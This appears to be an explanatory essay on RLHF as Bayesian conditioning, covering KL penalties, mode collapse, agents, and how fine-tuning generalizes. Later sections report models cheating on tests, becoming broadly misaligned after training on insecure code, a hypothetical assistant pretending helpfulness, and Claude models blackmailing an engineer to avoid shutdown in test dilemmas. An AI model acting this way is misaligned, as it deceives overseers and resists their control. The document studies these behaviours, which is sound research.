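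Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) combines theory with training runs and finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty. With it, the model keeps some of its diversity but is less accurate on the training problems. This trade-off is worthwhile if the pre-trained model is already capable, but a weak model may need to change more than the penalty allows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward itself, and argues that badly specified rewards and poorly chosen penalties can't fully explain why it persists under careful tuning. It proposes changing how training credits rewards to outputs. The invented example fits both accounts, since maximizing average reward drives the imbalance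 and only a penalty with enough training time would reverse it.

This is relevant to whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. A common measure is Pass@K, the share of problems a model solves at least once in K attempts. Suppose a pre-trained model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 99% and 0%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 26% to about 50%. But given 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, and the trained model only one. *Differential Smoothing* reports that Pass@K falls as training proceeds, and *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) cites several studies in which training narrowed the range of tasks that models could solve.

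Falling Pass@K is evidence that training has made some existing solutions harder to reach, but it doesn't show that training can only bring out abilities the model already had in a useful sense. A solution that π would produce once in ten trillion samples is within its support, but in practice nobody would see it. If staged rewards make the model produce that solution routinely, the user has gained an ability, even though the change is a reweighting under the formula.

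Some developers drop the penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run in which the open model OLMo-2-7B trained on checkable problems with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, its reward climbed, while its measured KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. The lecture calls this a healthy run, so training can stay stable without a penalty, at least for that long.

In the discussion of Korbak's forum post about the result, a reader offered one explanation, arguing that when training changes a model only a little, limits on the size of each step can replace the penalty. Korbak agreed that this was plausible, but regarded such limits and early stopping as implicit KL penalties that still update a prior. That is reasonable as a loose description, but the exact formula doesn't apply. In the table above, stopping early keeps the model fairly close to π and still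 distorts the proportions.

The weight of the KL penalty, β, can also vary during training. According to *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per update to reach it. This is compatible with the Bayesian account, because the distribution with the highest expected reward at a given divergence also has the form π(x)exp(r(x)/β)/Z. But the developer then chooses how far the model moves from π, and learns only afterwards how strong a condition this corresponds to.

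Korbak and colleagues mention that their account had yet to explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The formula partly explains this. If the rewards of texts from π follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ideal update raises the average by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This relation holds across ideal models with different values of β. A training run at one value of β passes through models that may not be ideal for any value, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

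### Agents that act over many steps

The result so far covers a model that writes a text and receives a score. An agent also gets replies from its surroundings, such as search results or error messages, which it doesn't choose. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through. The proof follows the steps above, with trajectories in place of texts.

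They use it to get the effect of reinforcement learning from models whose weights they can't change. Their program runs several copies of the agent in parallel. At chosen steps, a second model estimates each copy's expected future reward, and the program discards weak copies and duplicates strong ones. With enough copies and accurate estimates, the surviving trajectories approximate samples from π*. In tests on simulated shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, this method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard form of reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that the Bayesian target is useful for agents and that fine-tuning is only one way to reach it.

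In the proof, however, Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's behavior as part of the policy, so the update reweights the environment's random outcomes along with the agent's choices. As a result, the agent in effect assumes that the best next state will always occur, however unlikely it is, as Korbak had described in a forum comment.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The pre-trained agent chooses each half the time, and β is 1. Updating over trajectories raises the probability of gambling to 85% and the chance that the gamble pays off to 94%. A real agent can't change the odds, so its best policy under the KL penalty depends on the average reward of each action, which is 1 for the sure reward and 0.5 for the gamble. Under that policy, it gambles only 38% of the time. The two calculations agree if the agent's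 actions fully determine what happens next, but conditioning on success and training for success differ when chance plays a part.

### What is the penalty for?

Readers of Korbak's forum post also disagreed about whether a Bayesian update is desirable. One argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs, with no randomness. The same reader said that someone who wants ten different answers should reward the model for differing from its earlier ones, since resemblance to web text is an odd way to get variety. On this view, the penalty is a practical aid that keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up.

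Another reader thought it very important that RLHF correspond to some condition on the original model, for two reasons. People may never be able to give reliable feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth, and staying close to existing data protects against optimizing for their mistakes. And if the aim is a good predictor of the world, one wants to preserve the pre-trained distribution.

Korbak traced the disagreement to whether the aim is to build a decision-maker that acts in the world or to model a distribution over texts. He added that the reward model's task is easier if it only has to judge text resembling the web. The second reader's argument is stronger for the safety proposals behind Jermyn's post, because they need a predictive model. The first reader's is stronger for an agent with a checkable goal, such as finding the shortest way through a maze.

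In the comments on Buck's post, davidad and Buck discussed whether conditioning protects against bad feedback. davidad argued that human raters favor impressive-looking made-up answers over "I don't know". Ordinary text has some correlation between looking well reasoned and being right, and davidad's concern was that reinforcement learning can break this correlation, while filtering preserves it. Buck replied that training with a KL penalty only reweights the original distribution, so he saw no general reason to expect worse results from it.

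Another participant, Erik Jenner, gave an example with two correlated quantities, which we can think of as persuasiveness and truth. Picking the most persuasive of a thousand samples will usually give above-average truth as well, but changing the model to make everything more persuasive might leave truth unchanged. If the two follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the ideal update under a KL penalty raises truth by half a standard deviation for every standard deviation of persuasiveness. Raising persuasiveness alone by the same amount results in a KL divergence one third larger. So the formula supports Buck's position, and davidad's worry applies when training misses the optimum or the network can't represent it.

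LawrenceC also objected that conditioning on a high score from a flawed reward has the same problems as training on a yes-or-no version of that reward. If a third of the texts above the threshold are persuasive but made up, a third of the conditioned model's output will be too. Conditioning keeps the original proportions, which only helps if most high-scoring texts were already good.

He also described a case where the choice of method matters. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one faulty sentence scores 100,000. Conditioning on a reward above 99 leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the faulty sentence. Fine-tuning on the raw score with a KL penalty would need a penalty coefficient β above about 7,200 to keep that chance below half, which would raise the probability of a sentence scoring 100 by only 1.4% relative to one scoring 0. Capping the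 reward at 100 removes the problem.

A comment on the LessWrong post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model may cheat while still writing well. This is plausible because a slight change of style can add more to the KL divergence than a decision to cheat. If π would decide to cheat in one text out of a thousand, a model that always does so adds about 6.9 to the KL divergence, however long the text is. A change of style that adds 0.05 per token adds 50 over a thousand tokens.

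## Which condition does a fine-tuned model learn?

Two models can receive the same reward and stay equally close to the pre-trained distribution, yet behave differently on texts unlike those used in training. This problem underlies Jermyn's fifth claim, that nobody understands how the conditions set by fine-tuning generalize.

In Jermyn's example, a reward for positive sentiment fits both a world where people are kinder and one where laws forbid gloomy writing. If people are kinder, descriptions of them helping one another should become more common. If laws forbid gloomy writing, such descriptions could become rarer, because a society with such laws probably has little trust.

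### Where the ambiguity comes from

If the reward has a value for every possible text and training reaches the optimum, the rewards fully determine how each text's probability changes, leaving nothing to interpret. Suppose a dry report of neighbors mending a roof and a dry report of neighbors suing each other both get a neutral score. The exact update keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same. A model that had learned "people are kinder" would depart from this update by making the first report more common relative to the second, and a model that had learned "the law restricts writing" might depart from it in the opposite direction.

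The ambiguity arises because even a large real training run scores only a tiny fraction of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Each adjustment to the weights also changes the probabilities of unscored texts, in ways that depend on the network as well as the reward. Developers usually train on answers to a limited set of prompts, and they compute both the reward and the KL penalty on those answers. The model's answers to other kinds of prompts don't affect the training objective, so the penalty doesn't directly limit how much those answers change.

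It also matters what one takes the evidence to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pre-trained model allows for three kinds of world.

| World | Share of texts that are cheerful | Initial probability | Given that one text is cheerful | Given that ten texts from the same world are all cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 90% | 80% | 0.1% |
| Kinder people | 60% | 8% | 14% | 6.5% |
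| Gloomy writing banned | 90% | 2% | 5% | 93.4% |

The fourth column shows the exact update from the previous section. It makes every text cheerful, but most of those texts still come from the ordinary world. The last column treats the training texts as repeated reports from a single world, and ten of them are enough to make a ban the most likely explanation. People who say that a model "concludes" something from its training usually have this second calculation in mind. Korbak's derivation doesn't justify it, so we need experiments to find out whether fine-tuning behaves that way.

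### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Both calculations assume that the trained model still predicts texts from some world. Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption, as applied to RLHF, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, RLHF produces a predictive model under a particular condition rather than, for example, an agent that pursues reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that this claim about models trained in practice is stronger than the mathematical result, which concerns only the limit of training.

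Whether a fine-tuned model is a predictive model or an agent with its own goal matters a great deal for safety. With a predictive model, developers can look for a safe condition and then choose a reward that imposes it. An agent would keep pursuing its goal under any condition, possibly while deceiving its developers.

Hubinger and colleagues considered the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". In its favor, RLHF starts from a model that they expect to be predictive, and the KL penalty should help to keep it so. They also describe two ways it could fail:

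- Predicting people requires machinery for predicting how agents pursue goals. Training for helpfulness might at first yield a prediction of a very helpful agent. Further training could then strip away everything except that agent's core process for choosing actions, and the model would use this process directly.
- A prompt supplies the condition from outside, but after RLHF the weights have to encode it. A full description of the right kind of helpful agent could be long. An agent with a simple goal, which works out during training what will earn reward, might take less to encode.

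The first failure is a danger if the result of training depends heavily on the starting point, while the second is a danger if training tends toward the simplest solution wherever it starts. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold in the first case, because the model's start as a predictor then has more influence on the result. Developers could also mix ordinary text prediction into RLHF, so that the model must still be able to predict everything else.

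Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model learns. A reward for helpfulness fits both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues contrast a reward for having a cat in a camera's view, which has an obvious meaning, with a reward for images that people find beautiful. The second could teach the model that the world is more beautiful than it had seemed, or that the images come from somebody who wants the rater's approval.

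"Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning" proposes making rewards easier to interpret by asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, it suggests at least putting bounds on the reward. Either method gives better control over the strength of the update. But like the prompt about Alice, neither distinguishes a sincerely helpful AI from one pretending to be helpful. If raters give a sincere answer and a pretender's answer the same 90% chance of being helpful, both get the same reward, and the odds between sincerity and pretense remain the same as after pre-training.

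### Insecure code and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have broad effects, a result now known as emergent misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment, they fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant's code contained security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational.

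In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this as an inference about a character. They propose that pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over characters, or personas, including many possible versions of the assistant. Each later training example pairs an input with an output, and makes the versions that would have given that output more probable and the others less probable. Somebody who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a model to do this makes a malicious assistant more probable in every other conversation too.

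For example, suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000. A malicious assistant would write insecure code half the time, and an ordinary one 1 time in 20. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds by ten, so three answers bring them to even and six bring them to 1,000 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code as a teaching example, both kinds of assistant would provide it, so the odds wouldn't change. This would explain why the educational version of the data was harmless.

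Marks and colleagues give two further examples from Betley's group. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. Another, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one of the first when told the year was 1984.

A simpler explanation also accounts for much of this. A network may represent many kinds of bad behavior with overlapping patterns of internal activity, so that strengthening one strengthens the others without any inference about who is speaking. The educational data would then do little harm because the request already makes insecure code likely, so training would change the weights only slightly.

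Evidence from inside the models suggests that prompting and training work in similar ways, but it doesn't rule out the simpler account. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a pattern of activity that researchers can turn up or down to strengthen or weaken the misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Chen and colleagues found that prompts and training shift traits such as "evil" through the same internal representations. Marks and colleagues take this to suggest that the shifts during training "can be regarded as conditioning", which is close to Jermyn's first claim. But Betley and colleagues trained on example texts without a reward, so Korbak's derivation doesn't apply to their result.

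### Asking for the bad behavior

If the effect of an example depends on what it implies, developers should be able to change that effect by changing the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this in four settings, fine-tuning models on examples that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one setting, the example programs cheated on their tests. In another, the solutions to mathematics problems always matched the user's guess, which could teach a model to confirm mistaken beliefs.

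Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for a bad habit, such as hard-coding a solution that passes the tests. When tested without the instruction, the model had learned less of the bad habit and kept most of the skill the training was meant to teach. Irrelevant changes to the training prompt had a much smaller effect, and inoculation worked better than a method that changed only the prompt used after training. Tan and colleagues, working at the same time, found that inoculation can also prevent emergent misalignment.

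Marks and colleagues count this in favor of their model, since obeying a request to cheat is not evidence of bad character. Wichers and colleagues propose instead that if the instruction already makes the model cheat, training has little left to change, so it puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general. In line with this, prompts that drew out more of the bad behavior before training usually worked better as inoculation. An exception was a model without instruction training, where some prompts worked even though they had produced no cheating beforehand. The method requires the developer to know the bad behavior in advance, and the trained models sometimes complied more with harmful requests.

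The two explanations mostly make the same predictions. In *Research note on window shifting training*, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh tested one of them using answer length, which is easier to measure than character. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 500 answers, with prompts that asked for shorter or longer answers than the data contained. The change in the model's answer length depended on the gap between the length of the training answers and the length the prompt normally produced. When the training answers were a quarter of the length that the prompt normally produced, the trained model's answers became about half as long. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

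The same experiment had a side effect that can be read as inference about the assistant. After training on fairly short answers to prompts that asked for very long ones, GPT-4.1 varied the length of its answers much less in response to instructions, and a measure of that variation fell from 0.81 to 0.29. The training data fit an assistant that ignores requests about length, and the model became more like one. However, the choice of training prompt made no such difference in a second test, in which Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh trained GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to programming problems, using prompts for and against cheating. The prompts produced very different rates of cheating before training, but all the trained models behaved alike. Under both explanations, the models should have differed, unless the honest solutions had removed most of the cheating that a prompt could affect.

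### Is the effect real or an artifact of the test?

Inoculation experiments train with one prompt and test with another, and this change may itself hide what the model has learned. Other researchers examined this problem in seven setups. In one, they trained a Qwen model on playful French answers with a fixed instruction to be playful, aiming to keep the French and lose the playfulness. Without the instruction, the model lost much of both. Irrelevant prompts also suppressed one or both traits.

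Replacing the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings brought back most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. In most other setups, the unwanted trait came back as well. With insecure code, rewording eliminated the benefit of inoculation. Switching from one neutral prompt in training to another in testing was enough to noticeably reduce emergent misalignment.

These researchers conclude that the changed prompt explains part of the effect, how large a part depends on the setup, and inoculation itself accounts for most of it when the method succeeds. They ran each configuration only once, and in one setup, which combined Spanish with capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread further. They also note that if the instruction asks for exactly what the data contain, the model has nothing left to learn from them, good or bad.

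Their objection is a problem for the evidence about inoculation, but it fits Jermyn's worry well. "The assistant speaks French" and "the assistant speaks French when told to be playful" are both consistent with every training example. Running the model without the instruction tests which one it learned.

### Limits of the persona account

Marks and colleagues explicitly discuss the idea that fine-tuning is conditioning. On this view, training examples are evidence, and the trained model is still purely a predictor, but one that assigns new probabilities to possible contexts. They consider this "somewhat too strong" for the evidence, although their own account uses the same Bayesian language. They allow that training can add new abilities, and they leave open whether the assistant's character explains everything the system does.

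One experiment uses a message in which a user flips a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will calculate a dice probability, and if it lands tails, Claude will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the message with different tasks, it generally favored the outcome leading to the task it preferred, while its pre-trained version typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

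An accurate predictor of coin flips would have no such bias. The bias could mean that the model has acquired the assistant's preferences, or that traits of the assistant leak into other text. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to predict contexts in which events go the way the assistant would like. This last possibility closely resembles Jermyn's kinder world, because training on the assistant's replies would have changed the model's predictions about everything else. It would still be a kind of conditioning, though an unintended one.

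### Teaching reasons

Jermyn returned to the problem of generalization in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic. The researchers tried to correct the behavior of older Claude models in fictional ethical dilemmas, where the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They think the main cause was that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model faced a dramatic scenario and could act through software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in stories. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

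The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehavior across three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values and ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data, 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%. A set of only 3 million tokens, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI just gave advice, worked equally well. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

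The weak first result is hard to explain on a simple Bayesian reading. If each example were independent evidence about one character, 10,000 of them should have been enough to identify it. The persona account could still explain the result, because in many of those examples the assistant just ignored the chance to misbehave, which an unprincipled assistant might also do. An assistant that explains why blackmail is wrong gives better evidence of its principles. But the model may simply have learned to think through ethical questions before acting, which would produce the same improvement.

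Training on documents is harder to explain as imitation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pre-trained model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on a generic set of conversations. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other experiments, the benefit of training on constitutional documents survived reinforcement learning. The researchers themselves describe the method as updating the model's "prior" about how AIs behave. They don't derive this description from a reward or a KL penalty, and its connection to Jermyn's 2022 argument is an interpretation.

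An earlier experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, isolates the effect more cleanly. They trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German. Conditioning on a fact about a character predicts this result, while mere reinforcement of demonstrated behavior doesn't.

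Kutasov and colleagues also found two cases of the ambiguity that Jermyn described. In the first case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its training was compatible with both a general principle and a rule for one kind of scenario. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training examples, would produce much the same behavior. In the second, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The documents had taught them about Claude's values but had not fully taught them that those values were their own.

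Concern about generalization now extends well beyond Jermyn's original readers. In *Alignment and distrust*, Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calling generalization the "fundamental challenge" of alignment, because capable models work in settings increasingly unlike their training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists generalization among the research directions of Anthropic's interpretability team and says the team works partly to anticipate how training will shape models' alignment.
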